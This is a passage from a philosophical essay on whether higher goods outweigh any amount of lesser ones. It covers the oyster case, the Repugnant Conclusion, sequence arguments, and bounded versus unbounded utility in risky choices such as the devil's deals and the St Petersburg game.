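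Kraut prefers to say that human goods belong to a higher order, so that enough of them is better than any amount of the oyster's pleasure, even if that pleasure never loses value. He compares a student who writes a few A papers with one who writes many C papers. The comparison is not very helpful, because we judge students by how well they write rather than by their total output, and McTaggart and his opponents disagree about whether we should judge lives by their totals.

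He also says that the judgement needs no further explanation, because our experience of both kinds of good makes it self-evident. Experience can tell us what a mildly pleasant taste is like, but nobody has experienced ninety million years of one, and McTaggart's argument depends on the length.

In a version without the oyster, Derek Parfit imagines that he could either live for another hundred years of extremely high quality, the Century of Ecstasy, or live forever with a life always barely worth living, the Drab Eternity. The only good things in the Drab Eternity are muzak (bland background music) and potatoes. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz quote him as accepting that each drab day would have some value for him, but denying that any amount of this value could be as good as the Century of Ecstasy.

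Parfit's choice is between the century and the Drab Eternity, which never ends. If longer drab lives are better than shorter ones, and even an endless one is worse than the century, then every finite one is worse too. The reverse inference would need more support, because someone might prefer the century to every finite drab life and still choose an endless one over the century.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz show that someone who thinks only pleasure matters need not side with McTaggart. Jonathan Riley had argued that on such a view each unit of pleasure contributes as much as any other, so their values must simply add up. In a life with ten equal pleasures, each does account for a tenth of the total, but that doesn't settle how much an eleventh would add. A person who cares only about pleasure can think that moments of mild pleasure add less and less as they accumulate, up to a ceiling, and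 that the ceiling is higher for moments of intense pleasure.

John Stuart Mill is often listed among those who believe in superior goods. He wrote that people who know both kinds of pleasure would not give up a higher one for "any quantity of the other pleasure which their nature is capable of." But a person can experience only so much pleasure in a lifetime, so someone could pass Mill's test by refusing eighty years of lower pleasures and still accept eighty million years of them. Saunders, in *J. S. Mill's Conception of Utility*, argues that Mill isn't committed to giving higher pleasures absolute priority, and that quality and quantity of pleasure can be traded off, as they can with wine.

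### When the good is people

Similar comparisons arise for whole populations. The Total Principle ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's wellbeing. In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, Parfit applies it to a series of populations, from A, whose members live very well, to Z, which is enormous and whose members have lives barely worth living. Nobody in Z suffers, but all they have is muzak and potatoes. The Total Principle ranks Z as the best.

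Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. In his original wording, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion*, any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life is worse, other things being equal, than some much larger population whose members' lives are barely worth living. Suppose the ten billion have a wellbeing of 100 each and the people in the larger population, Z, have 0.1 each. Z is then better under the Total Principle if it contains more than ten trillion people.

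Here, too, many people accept a modest preference without accepting the unlimited one. They think twenty billion flourishing people are better than ten billion, or that an extra person with a mildly good life makes the world slightly better, but they don't think a large enough number of mildly good lives would be better than ten billion excellent ones.

They can avoid the conclusion by capping the total value of drab lives, so that each additional one improves the world but together they never add more than a fixed amount. This is mathematically the same as levelling off the oyster's pleasure, but it is harder to justify across people than within one life, where the same person has all the earlier days. The trillionth person enjoys her potatoes just as much as she would if she were the only person alive, so it seems odd that her life should add less to the world because of strangers she will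 never meet.

A ceiling on the value of good lives also causes trouble when some lives are bad. Suppose all good lives together can never add more than 1,000 to the value of the world, and each miserable life subtracts 1, without limit. If one life in a million is miserable, a world of two billion people contains 2,000 miserable lives, so its total value is −1,000 or lower, even though nearly everyone in it is happy. Putting a ceiling on the badness of misery would avoid this result, but then adding more miserable people to a world that already had enough of them would hardly make it worse. According to Arrhenius and Rabinowicz, Parfit discussed the ceiling but did not endorse it, because it has other counterintuitive implications. The example is less troubling if the ceiling applies only to drab lives, since it isn't clearly wrong to say that 2,000 people in torment outweigh two billion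 people living drab lives.

A person's view about oysters doesn't determine her view about Z. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz point out that superiority can appear when pleasures combine into a life, when lives combine into a population, or at both stages. Ruth could consistently think that enough mild pleasure would make one life better than Haydn's, and that no number of lives like those in Z would be better than ten billion lives like Haydn's.

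### Trading quality for quantity

The best-known objection to superiority is the sequence argument, also called the spectrum or continuum argument. It passes from the excellent good to the mediocre one in small steps and makes up for each loss of quality with more quantity. Applied to Parfit's two lives, it has three premises:

1. There is a series of kinds of life, running from ecstatic to drab, in which each kind is only slightly worse than the one before.
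2. For any length of life of one kind, some longer life of the next kind is at least as good.
3. If one life is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third.

It follows that some length of drab life is at least as good as the Century of Ecstasy. Suppose quality runs from 100 down to 1, and doubling the length of a life always makes up for losing one point of quality. Then two hundred years at 99 are at least as good as a hundred years at 100, four hundred years at 98 are at least as good as two hundred at 99, and so on. After 99 steps, the life consists of about 6 × 10³¹ years of muzak and potatoes, and Ruth has to call it at least as good as the century.

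Each exchange seems very favorable. Few people would turn down an extra hundred years of near-ecstasy to avoid a barely noticeable drop in quality. Since the argument is valid, anyone who still prefers the century has to reject a premise. Arguments that trade probability for quantity in the same way raise further questions about gambles.

### Where the break has to come

Critics of superiority, such as Jesper Ryberg, used to argue that if no amount of one pleasure can match another, the same must be true of two neighbouring pleasures somewhere along the series, even though they barely differ. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz show in *Millian Superiorities* (2005) that this is false for strong superiority but true for weak superiority.

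Ruth's concerts, films and crosswords are a counterexample to the claim about strong superiority. Three films are better than one concert, and three crosswords are better than one film. But nine crosswords are not better than one concert, because together they are worth slightly less than 4.

The mistake is to assume that the rate at which Ruth would swap one film for crosswords holds for all three films. Suppose the values of different activities add up. The first three crosswords are worth 3.5, which is more than a film. But by the time Ruth swaps her last film, worth 3, she already has six crosswords, and three more add only about 0.05.

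Vinding (2020), in *Lexical views without abrupt breaks*, makes the same point with bad things. Suppose that three seconds of torture are worse than any amount of toe-stubbing, but one second is not. In a series that runs from one second of toe-stubbing to one, two and then three seconds of torture, enough of any item is worse than a single case of the next. Enough toe-stubbing is worse than one second of torture, and three separate one-second tortures are worse than a single two-second torture. Yet no amount of toe-stubbing is as bad as three seconds of torture.

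This refutes the claim that there must be an abrupt strong break. But most steps in Vinding's series change how long the torture lasts, while people who use sequence arguments usually have changes in intensity in mind. And his series still contains a weak break, because three seconds of torture are worse than any amount of toe-stubbing.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove that a weak break is unavoidable if the ranking is complete and transitive. Suppose some number of concerts is better than any number of crosswords. If that number of concerts is also better than any number of films, concerts are weakly superior to films. If it isn't, some number of films is at least as good as those concerts, and so better than any number of crosswords, which makes films weakly superior to crosswords. The same reasoning works for a series of any length, so if the Century of Ecstasy is better than every drab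 life, the second premise of the sequence argument must fail somewhere.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz disagreed about what to conclude from this and left the decision to the reader. Knutsson (2016), in a survey of the debate, reports that Arrhenius finds weak superiority between near neighbours implausible, while Rabinowicz isn't worried by it. If Arrhenius is right, superiority between the ends must be an illusion too. In support of Rabinowicz, one can argue that weak superiority is not a dramatic difference in value. Walks are weakly superior to concerts in the example above, but nobody would infer that a walk is far better than a concert.

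The position of the break also matters. Suppose that in the series beginning with the Century of Ecstasy, doubling keeps working for the first fifty steps, which brings Ruth to a life of about 10¹⁷ years at quality 50. If the break comes next, she must say that this life is better than any life at quality 49, however long. That is strange, but less strange than saying that a single day at 50 is better than any number of days at 49. The claim is also far beyond anything she could check by imagining such lives.

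### Whether each part counts for the same

These results allow gentle breaks only because the value of another film can depend on how many Ruth has already seen. The opposite assumption, which philosophers call independence, is that one thing is at least as good as another exactly when replacing the second with the first, in any collection, gives a collection at least as good as the original.

Under independence, weak superiority implies strong superiority. Suppose three crosswords are at least as good as one concert. If Ruth has ten concerts, she can swap each one for three crosswords, and by independence no swap makes her worse off. Her thirty crosswords are therefore at least as good as the ten concerts. The same goes for any number of concerts, so concerts aren't even weakly superior to crosswords in this case. They can be weakly superior only if a single concert is better than any number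 of crosswords.

Independence therefore makes the sequence argument much more powerful. If one end of a series is strongly superior to the other, some item in the series must be strongly superior to its neighbour. A single minute of one pleasure would then be better than any amount of another that is almost as intense, which is very hard to believe.

People who accept superiority thus have good reason to reject independence. Independence is obviously false for useful objects. A knife may be worth more than a fork to someone who has neither, but someone who already has a knife would rather have the fork. G. E. Moore argued that independence can also fail for things valued for their own sake, so that the value of a whole need not be the sum of the values of its parts. This seems right within a life, where a tenth identical afternoon may add less than the first. It is more doubtful across separate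 people, because a person's life doesn't become repetitive to them when others live the same way.

It would be a mistake to think that someone who keeps independence must treat higher goods as infinitely valuable. Ruth could rank collections the way a dictionary orders words, first by the number of concerts and then, only if these are equal, by the number of crosswords. She would prefer two concerts and no crosswords to one concert and a million crosswords. This ranking satisfies independence, and finite numbers can represent it. If a collection has a concerts and b crosswords, it can have the score

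a + b/(b + 1).

The second term rises with every crossword but stays below 1, so no number of crosswords makes up for one fewer concert. Giving each concert infinite value would work worse, because two concerts would then be worth no more than one.

Griffin had something like the dictionary in mind when he said that a value can stay constant with each repetition and still never add up to another value. The formula has a ceiling, but its scores only preserve the order of Ruth's preferences, so the ceiling doesn't mean that she enjoys her thousandth crossword less than her first.

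### Other ways to resist the steps

A common objection to superiority is that any cutoff would be arbitrary. If no number of years at quality 49 can make up for a very long life at 50, why is the cutoff between 49 and 50 rather than at 30 or 70?

Some philosophers answer by looking for a natural boundary. Knutsson reports that Justin Klocksiem places one between discomfort and genuine pain. An ordinary hangnail is uncomfortable, but tearing it out badly is painful. On Klocksiem's view, a long enough episode of pain is worse than any length of discomfort. Erik Carlson suggests that a very good life needs most of the goods on a list that includes friendship, knowledge and freedom. Adding more of one good could keep improving a poor life slightly but would never make it very good. To become very good, the life must at some point gain a new kind of good, and Carlson thinks this step can't be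 arbitrarily small.

Both proposals make sense of the oyster case, because the oyster lacks nearly everything on Carlson's list. But pain can shade into discomfort, and a friendship can fade into acquaintance and then into merely recognising someone's face, so a critic can always ask for smaller steps around the proposed boundary. Carlson objects that calling these steps small in value already assumes no superiority between them. Knutsson replies that the critic could describe the steps in factual terms instead, such as small changes in how a pain feels, although he doubts that this would make the argument work.

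A gradually falling ceiling is less open to the charge of arbitrariness than a boundary is. In Ruth's model the ceilings are 10, 6 and 4, and weak superiority holds at both steps. With a hundred levels of quality, each with a slightly lower ceiling than the one above, it would hold at all 99 steps, and no step would be special. The drawback is that the total value of even ecstatic years must level off, and that a very long life at any level is better than every life at the level just below.

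Other replies assume a weaker ranking. If some lives are neither better than, worse than nor exactly as good as each other, the ranking is incomplete. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz show that the argument then supports only a milder break, in which no amount of the next good is better than a certain amount of the first. Ruth might well be unable to rank 10¹⁷ years at quality 50 against much longer lives at 49. Mozaffar Qizilbash appeals to vagueness instead. He seems to hold that serious illness is worse than any amount of non-serious illness, but that because "serious" has no sharp boundary, no illness need be worse than every amount of a slightly milder one.

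Larry Temkin rejects the third premise, transitivity. He and Stuart Rachels accept that more quantity can make up for a small difference in quality but not for a very large one. On their view, each life in the series can be better than the one before it even though the last is worse than the first. This matches many people's reactions, but if Ruth prefers each longer life to the one before it and also prefers the century to the last life, her preferences run in a circle. She might pay a little for each exchange and end up poorer, with the same century she started with. No value function can describe her preferences, so it no longer makes sense to ask whether her value function has a ceiling.

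Knutsson (2021), in *Many-valued logic and sequence arguments in value theory*, explores a less drastic change. In many-valued logic, a sentence can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. For example, if a man is losing his hair, "he is bald" might be true to degree 0.3. "This is at least as bad as that" could also be partly true. Transitivity then needs a rule for how true the conclusion must be, given how true the two comparisons behind it are.

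Suppose two comparisons are true to degrees x and y. Under one rule, the combined comparison must be at least as true as the less true of the two. A second rule guarantees only a degree of x × y, and a third only x + y − 1. Over a chain of ten comparisons, each true to degree 0.9, the first rule guarantees a degree of 0.9, the second about 0.35 and the third 0.

Knutsson proves that the sequence argument works under the first rule. If it is true to some degree that enough torture is worse than any amount of mild headache, then some pair of neighbours in the series stands in the same relation to at least that degree. Under the multiplication rule, the argument works against someone who says the claim about torture is completely true, but she can avoid this by saying it is only highly true. Under the third rule, the argument generally fails even if the claim is completely true. In one of his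 examples, superiority holds between the ends of the series to degree 0.7, but between each pair of neighbours only to degree 0.5.

He also gives a reason to distrust the first rule. Suppose A and B are very different bad things, and it is true to degree 0.25 that 100 units of A are at least as bad as 100 units of B, and also true to degree 0.25 that 100 units of B are at least as bad as 101 units of A. The rule then implies that it is true to at least degree 0.25 that 100 units of A are at least as bad as 101 units of A, which seems completely false.

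These results show that the argument depends on a strong form of transitivity. They don't show that betterness comes in degrees of truth, and Knutsson leaves open what such degrees would mean. A critic could object that a degree of 0.5 is still high for two pains that barely differ. Knutsson suggests that a weaker sequence argument might rely on implausibly high degrees between neighbours, and he leaves that argument for others to investigate.

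### The case for no ceiling

McTaggart's side can also argue directly that if a drab day is good for the person who lives it, and the next day is exactly like it, it's hard to see why the next should be worth less. The argument is even stronger for people, since each person in Z has only one life and values it no less because there are trillions of others. The Total Principle likewise counts equal benefits equally wherever they occur, so it sets no limit on their combined value, and its defenders don't have to explain why there would be one.

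Everyday policy also seems to let small goods outweigh very serious harms. Countries allow people to drive to the beach, though some of them will die on the way. Someone who thought that no amount of minor pleasure could outweigh a death would apparently have to ban these trips. She could reply that each driver accepts a very small risk for his own benefit, which is different from sacrificing one person's life for other people's minor pleasures. But the example shows that refusing to aggregate small goods would have consequences well beyond the oyster case.

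The remaining disagreement is largely about intuitions. According to Knutsson's survey, Alastair Norcross, John Broome and Alex Voorhoeve doubt our judgements about very large numbers, while Temkin and Rachels defend them. The doubt is reasonable, because most people picture a million oyster years and a billion in much the same way, and surveys suggest that people's answers about other goods often change little when the numbers change a lot. Someone imagining the Drab Eternity may also be picturing her own boredom, which would make the days bad and so change the case.

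Parfit replied that we can understand the belief that no number of people would be enough without imagining any particular large number. He is right that the belief is intelligible. Ruth doesn't need to picture a trillion crosswords to refuse to trade one concert for any number of them, if she has a general reason, such as that crosswords get repetitive. But without such a reason, understanding the belief gives her no grounds for thinking it true.

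Doubts about judgements involving large numbers also count against the sequence argument. Its early steps compare lives of a hundred and two hundred years, which people can judge fairly reliably. By the fiftieth step, they have to judge whether doubling a life of more than 10¹⁶ years makes up for a slight loss of quality. Anyone who distrusts Ruth's judgement that the century is better than 6 × 10³¹ drab years should be almost as wary of her judgement about that step.

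## Whether a tiny chance of a vast amount beats a sure good

In the sequence argument, a person gives up a little quality at each step for a lot more quantity. She could give up a little probability instead. If every exchange looks worth making, she may start with a sure good and end with a tiny chance of a vast amount. Beckstead and Thomas point out that probability has a precise scale with no natural boundary between high and low. This rules out a reply like Klocksiem's, which relies on a boundary between discomfort and pain.

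### Recklessness and timidity

Recklessness is claim (d), that for any sure amount and any chance, however small, a large enough amount at that chance is better. A person is timid if, however strictly we define a "slight" fall in probability, there are an amount x, a probability p and a slightly lower probability q such that she finds x with probability p no worse than any amount y with probability q. She gets nothing if she loses either gamble.

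Ruth is timid on the levelling function, where the value of her years approaches 2. A hundred years for certain are worth about 1.99805 to her. A 0.999 chance of a longer life, however long, is worth less than 0.999 × 2 = 1.998. So she won't accept a risk of one in a thousand to turn her hundred years into a trillion.

For someone who maximises expected utility, recklessness is equivalent to unbounded utility, and the proof takes only a few lines. Let u(x) be the utility of x units, with u(0) = 0.

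Suppose first that u has no ceiling. Then for any amount x and any probability p above zero, some amount y has a utility greater than u(x)/p. This means p × u(y) > u(x), so she prefers a probability p of getting y to having x for certain, which makes her reckless.

Now suppose she is reckless. Take an amount x with positive utility and any whole number k, and apply the definition with probability 1/k. There is some y for which u(y)/k > u(x), so u(y) is more than k times u(x). Since k can be as large as we like, u has no ceiling.

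When nothing Ruth could have instead was worth more than 1.5, she could meet the Archimedean condition, claim (c), without being reckless. A person can do the same even if no single amount of the good beats every rival. Suppose n units of a good have utility n/(n + 1), and every rival is worth less than 1. More than nine units beat a rival worth 0.9, and more than 99 beat a rival worth 0.99. Enough of the good beats each rival, although its utility never reaches 1. One unit for certain is worth 0.5, and an even chance of any larger number is worth less than that, so this person would not give up one unit for an even chance of a billion.

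A researcher could offer her many rivals and find each time that she prefers a large enough amount of the good. He would discover the ceiling on the good's value only by offering gambles or a rival worth at least 1. The Archimedean condition does imply unbounded utility if the rivals' values have no upper limit, because enough of the good must then be worth more than any of them.

### The devil's deals

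Beckstead and Thomas imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. He then offers a hundred years with probability 0.999², or about 0.998. Each new ticket multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

After 693 trades, the chance that the ticket works has fallen to about a half. After 50,000, the ticket is good for 10^50,000 years, but the chance that it works is less than one in 10²¹, so the person almost certainly dies that night.

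Each trade seems clearly worth making, since the prize grows tenfold for a tiny extra risk. Yet few people would swap a certain year for the last ticket. The same conflict arises whatever numbers the devil uses. Suppose a person starts with any amount for certain. If she is not timid, there is some standard of "slight" by which a large enough increase in the prize always makes up for a slight fall in probability. She can therefore keep exchanging until the probability is as low as we like. If her preferences are also transitive, she prefers the last gamble to the amount she started with, and is therefore reckless. So everyone must be timid, be reckless or have non-transitive preferences.

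Beckstead and Thomas find all three options unattractive and concentrate on the first two. Someone who chooses the third can accept every trade and still prefer the first ticket to the last, but her preferences are then circular, as they are on Temkin's view.

The argument needs Ruth to prefer the trade at each of its 50,000 steps. Her choice of ten years over the library shows none of these preferences, because it didn't involve a gamble. If she accepts the devil's first offer, that shows only one. To show that she isn't timid, her friend would need to know how she would respond from every starting amount and at every probability. He may think that any sensible person would accept every trade, but then he is relying on a view about what is sensible rather than on Ruth's choices.

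### Where two people stop

Suppose that Grace and Leo both maximise expected utility, and that the devil visits each of them. Grace values x years at x/(x + 100), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. Leo values each of the first ten years at 0.1. He values x years at log₁₀ x when x is ten or more. Ten years are worth 1 to him, a hundred 2 and a thousand 3, and his utility has no upper limit.

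The new ticket is 0.999 times as likely to win as the old one. To decide whether to trade, each of them can compare the value of the old prize with 0.999 times the value of the new one.

| Trade | Years on old and new tickets | Grace: old prize | Grace: 0.999 × new prize | Leo: old prize | Leo: 0.999 × new prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 and 10 | 0.0099 | 0.0908 | 0.1 | 0.999 |
| 5th | 10,000 and 100,000 | 0.9901 | 0.9980 | 4 | 4.995 |
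| 6th | 100,000 and 1,000,000 | 0.9990 | 0.9989 | 5 | 5.994 |
| 999th | 10^998 and 10^999 | almost 1 | just under 0.999 | 998 | 998.001 |
| 1,000th | 10^999 and 10^1,000 | almost 1 | just under 0.999 | 999 | 999 |
| 1,001st | 10^1,000 and 10^1,001 | almost 1 | just under 0.999 | 1,000 | 999.999 |

Grace accepts five trades, which leave her with a 99.5 per cent chance of a hundred thousand years, and refuses the sixth. No prize the devil could offer would change her mind, because a hundred thousand years are worth slightly more than 0.999 to her, which is more than a 0.999 chance of anything is worth. After the first five trades, her friends might well conclude, wrongly, that she wants as much life as she can get.

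Leo gains from each of the first 999 trades, which leave him with about a 37 per cent chance of 10^999 years. He is indifferent to the next trade and refuses the one after. He refuses only because a tenfold increase is no longer large enough to justify the added risk, so his refusal doesn't show that his utility has a ceiling. If the devil offered a hundredfold increase instead, to 10^1,002 years, Leo would accept, because the trade would be worth 0.999 × 1,002, or about 1,001, compared with 1,000 for refusing.

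So neither early acceptances nor a later refusal shows whether a person's utility is bounded. Grace and Leo differ because, at the point where each of them stops, some larger prize would always change Leo's mind but none would change Grace's.

### Prizes that grow faster

In *The Lifespan Dilemma*, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a series of deals that Leo would never refuse. He credits the underlying argument to Wei Dai, who had used it against unbounded utility functions. You begin with an 80 per cent chance of living for 10^(10^10) years and a 20 per cent chance of dying within the hour. For a penny, you can replace the number of years with ten to the power of that number, but your chance of survival falls by one part in a million, to 79.99992 per cent.

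On Leo's function, the starting prize is worth ten billion. The new prize is worth 10^(10^10), a 1 followed by ten billion zeros, so the extra risk hardly matters. The same is true of every later trade. After about 2.3 billion trades, Leo has one chance in 10^1,000 of an unimaginably long life, and otherwise dies within the hour.

Even these deals wouldn't trap everyone whose utility is unbounded. The starting prize can be written as a tower of three tens, each the exponent of the one below it, and each trade adds another ten. Someone who values a life by the number of tens in the tower would stop just short of a million trades, for the same reason that Leo stopped at about a thousand. Yudkowsky has a later offer for her too, in which the height of the new tower is itself a tower of ten tens and the chance of survival falls by only one part in ten billion.

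For any list of growing prizes that the devil fixes in advance, there is an unbounded utility function with which a person eventually stops trading. One such function assigns a value of 1 to the first prize, 2 to the second, 3 to the third and so on. But if the devil knows her utility function and it is unbounded, he can always choose prizes large enough to keep her trading.

Yudkowsky thinks the Repugnant Conclusion has an obvious answer, but he admits that this dilemma confuses him. In his story, the person who has made all the trades is so unhappy with the result that he pays a second penny to return to the original gamble. One reader replied that people's feelings need not form a consistent system, so people should refuse at some arbitrary step. Refusing would stop the trades, but if no larger prize would change the person's mind at that step, he is timid there.

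### The case against unbounded utility

Doubts about unbounded utility began with a game that Nicolaus Bernoulli described in 1713. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is $1 for heads on the first toss, $2 on the second, $4 on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds 50 cents to the expected prize (½ × $1, ¼ × $2, and so on), so the total is infinite, and a person who maximised expected money would pay any price to play. Peters (2010), in *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox*, reports that people rarely offer more than $10 to play.

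The game became known as the St Petersburg paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* notes that it isn't strictly a paradox, because no contradiction follows. But it seems absurd that a rational person should pay millions for one play. Gabriel Cramer objected in 1728 that nobody could pay the largest prizes. Capping the prizes at a billion dollars reduces the expected prize to about $15. This objection applies to a casino, but not to goods like happy years if we stipulate that the supply is large enough.

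Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738 that the utility of money grows with its logarithm. For someone with no other money, the original game is then worth exactly as much as $2 for certain. But logarithmic utility has no upper limit, so the problem returns when the prizes grow faster. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version with prizes of $10², $10⁴, $10⁸, $10¹⁶ and so on. If their utilities are 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, each possible prize adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is again infinite. The same method works for any unbounded utility function, since there is always a prize with a utility of at least 2, one of at least 4, and so on. The mathematician Karl Menger concluded in 1934 that only bounded utility functions are acceptable.

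Peters objects that in the game Menger used against Bernoulli, even the worst prize is more than six times the player's wealth. Someone who staked a fortune on it would be certain to come out ahead, though Menger thought no normal person would do so. *Menger 1934 revisited* (2011) also calls Menger's conclusion incorrect and traces the mistake to a questionable step in Bernoulli's own calculation.

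Peters is right about that example, but we can replace it with one in which the player has something to lose. Suppose Leo has 10^1,000 years for certain, which have a utility of 1,000 for him. The devil offers to exchange them for a St Petersburg game with prizes of 10², 10⁴, 10⁸ years and so on. Leo accepts, though he has a 511 in 512 chance of ending up with fewer years than he started with. His choice doesn't depend on the infinite sum. He would still accept if the game stopped after 1,001 tosses and paid nothing for a longer run of tails, because its expected utility would be 1,001.

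Kenneth Arrow later gave Menger's conclusion a more general basis. In *Relative Net Utility and the Saint Petersburg Paradox* (2019), Arrow's theorem is that any utility function meeting the conditions of expected utility theory must be bounded both above and below. Unbounded utility conflicts with one of these conditions, continuity. Leo ranks ten sure years above nothing and below the St Petersburg game, so continuity requires some chance of playing the game to be exactly as good to him as the ten years. But even a one-in-a-trillion chance of playing has infinite expected utility, so no such chance exists. Leo can escape the theorem by applying the conditions only to gambles with finitely many outcomes, but he then needs another way to evaluate gambles with infinitely many.

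In *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization*, Lehmann summarises Robert Aumann's argument against unbounded utility. If utility were unbounded, then for any probability, however small, there would be some prize so good that a person should give up a long and happy life for that chance of winning it, and die if they don't win. Aumann finds this unreasonable, and Lehmann agrees. But Lehmann points out that the argument doesn't rule out infinite utilities, because someone could treat the long and happy life itself as infinitely valuable.

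Aumann's argument is convincing for prizes like money, which are hard to enjoy without a long life. It is less convincing when the prize is a much longer happy life. Anyone who thinks each happy year is worth as much as the one before already believes a long enough happy life would be a million times better than an ordinary long one, so she may not share Aumann's reaction. Still, nearly everyone would hesitate to take the gamble, and Leo has to explain why.

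Recklessness causes trouble even for people who don't maximise expected utility. Beckstead and Thomas consider two principles:

- If one gamble will turn out at least as well as another whatever happens, it is at least as good.
- If one gamble is better than every possible outcome of another, it is better than the other gamble.

Suppose Ruth is reckless and has one sure year. Then an even chance of a large enough first prize is better than the year. A quarter chance of a large enough second prize is better than the first prize for certain, an eighth chance of a large enough third prize is better than the second for certain, and so on. On the linear function, the first three prizes could be 3, 13 and 105 years. Now suppose a single gamble includes all the prizes, with a probability of ½ for the first, ¼ for the second, ⅛ for the third, and so on. By the first principle, this gamble is at least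 as good as a quarter chance of the second prize alone, which is better than the first prize for certain. The same reasoning applies to every prize, so the gamble is better than each of its own outcomes. By the second principle, it is then better than itself, which is impossible.

So Ruth must give up one of the principles. If she gives up the second, she faces an odd situation when she holds tickets for two separate plays of this gamble. The tickets are equally good before she plays either, yet whatever she wins with one, she would rather have the other, unplayed ticket than her winnings.

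Leo's best defence may be the familiar doubt about whether we can judge very large numbers well. Beckstead and Thomas add that our dislike of recklessness may come partly from suspicions that would be sensible in real life, such as that the devil is lying or that we are hallucinating him. This could explain much of the reaction to the last ticket, but it doesn't answer the argument about the two principles, which doesn't depend on estimating how good any prize is.

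### The case against a ceiling

Bounded utility avoids these problems, but it makes people extremely cautious in other cases. Imagine Ruth has the levelling function and must choose between two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives her 300 happy years and tails gives her an hour of misery. In the second, heads gives her 10⁸⁰ happy years and tails gives her an hour and one second of misery. Suppose an extra second of misery is as bad for her as the first extra second of happy life is good. The extra second of misery then lowers her utility by about 4 billionths, while all the happy years after the three-hundredth together raise it by about 2 billionths, so she chooses the first toss.

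Beckstead and Thomas give a similar example, with ten billion years in place of 300. If the function leveled off more slowly, the problem would arise at longer lives, but every function with a ceiling has some point beyond which any number of further years counts for less than a second of misery. In a related result, the economist Matthew Rabin derived extreme caution about large bets from ordinary caution about small ones.

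This caution also applies to prizes that a person probably won't win. A raffle might offer one chance in ten of saving 1,000 lives. In an altered version, a win has a 99 per cent chance of saving 10,000 lives and a 1 per cent chance of failing and saving only 999. The alteration seems an obvious improvement. Each further alteration multiplies the larger number by ten and takes one life from the failure case. After a thousand alterations, the raffle saves 10^1,003 lives with a probability of 0.099 and otherwise saves nobody. A timid person may hold that the original raffle was no worse than this one. If so, she must reject one of the alterations and hold that one life in the unlikely failure case outweighs a tenfold increase in the case that is 99 times as likely.

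A ceiling on total value does not protect people from strange bets on unlikely events either. Historians in a utopia might believe that the past was excellent but be unable to rule out a conspiracy to hide its horrors. One policy would modestly benefit everyone alive if the good history is true. Another would give similar benefits to only a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true. If the good history has already brought total value close to its ceiling, the first policy adds almost nothing. The second could therefore be better, even though it will almost certainly help nobody.

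An upper limit on value is more plausible for some goods than for others. Beckstead and Thomas concede that extra years of one person's life might have bounded value, though they doubt it. They find a limit on the badness of suffering much harder to believe, since another year of torment doesn't seem less bad after many earlier ones. Ruth could therefore be timid about happy years but negatively reckless about suffering, in which case she would accept a long period of certain pain to avoid a tiny risk of a much longer one.

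Uncertainty about which theory is right may also undermine the ceiling. Suppose Ruth gives 99 per cent of the weight to the levelling function and 1 per cent to the linear one. Her combined function is

0.99 × 2(1 − 2^(−n/10)) + 0.01 × n/10.

The first part never exceeds 1.98, but the second grows without limit, so she is reckless after all. Beckstead and Thomas show that this happens to anyone who gives any credence to a reckless theory, provided that they treat uncertainty about values like any other uncertainty and accept every judgement their theories all share. Ruth might respond by acting on the theory she thinks most likely. She would then keep her ceiling, but would have to ignore the 1 per cent even when it made a large difference.

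### Whether distant lives should matter

The most discussed argument against timidity concerns the creation of happy people. If the total value of happy lives has a ceiling, and distant galaxies already contain enormous numbers of happy people, the world may be close to that ceiling. Lifting hundreds of millions of people out of poverty would then add almost no value. This is hard to believe, because events in those galaxies have no connection with the people we could help.

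Beckstead and Thomas extend the argument to every timid view about the number of happy lives. Here n and N are numbers of happy lives, and p and q are the probabilities of two separate events.

| Option | If the first event happens (p) | If the second happens (q) | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | n | 0 | 0 |
| B | n | n | 0 |
| C | n + N | 0 | 0 |

B gives n lives with probability p + q, and C gives a much larger number, N, with the slightly lower probability p. A timid person must say that in some case like this C is no better than B, even if N is a trillion times n and q is less than a trillionth of p. Now suppose that the n lives in the first column are in another galaxy and will exist or not whatever she does, so she can affect only the difference from A. She must still say that C is no better than B, even though B creates n lives here with only the tiny probability q, and C creates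 a trillion times as many with a probability more than a trillion times as high.

This argument is weaker against a ceiling on the value of Ruth's own years. It is not strange for her past to affect how much another century would add to her life, since both are part of the same life.

Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, replies that the principle behind the galaxy argument, which he calls separability, conflicts with stochastic dominance, a widely accepted principle of decision theory. Separability is the principle that adding the same distant gamble to two local options never changes which of them is better. According to stochastic dominance, one gamble is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of goodness and more likely to reach some.

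Russell's proof uses a St Petersburg game whose prizes are happy lives. Game W creates 2 lives with probability ½, 4 with probability ¼, 8 with probability ⅛, and so on. Games X and Y have the same probabilities, but each prize is one life smaller (1, 3, 7, and so on), so W is better than either. By separability, playing W both here and in a distant galaxy is better than playing X here and Y there.

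But we can link the games with an extra coin. Let w be the number of lives that W creates. If the coin lands heads, X creates 1 life and Y creates 2w − 1. If it lands tails, the numbers are swapped. X and Y still have the probabilities above. For example, X creates one life half the time, when the coin lands heads. Either way, X and Y together create 2w lives, as many as two copies of W. X and Y together can't be better than two copies of W if both pairs always create the same number of lives.

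If only the number of happy lives matters, then either separability or stochastic dominance must be false. Russell keeps stochastic dominance and concludes that our intuitions about ignoring distant events, however strong, aren't trustworthy.

This doesn't refute recklessness or fully restore the case for a ceiling, because the contradiction depends on a game with infinitely many possible prizes. Separability could still hold for gambles with finitely many outcomes. Russell proves that this weaker principle implies recklessness when combined with stochastic dominance and the assumption that enough good in one place can always make up for a loss in another. Defenders of recklessness would have to explain why distant events should be irrelevant to finite gambles but not to infinite ones, and Russell leaves open whether they can.

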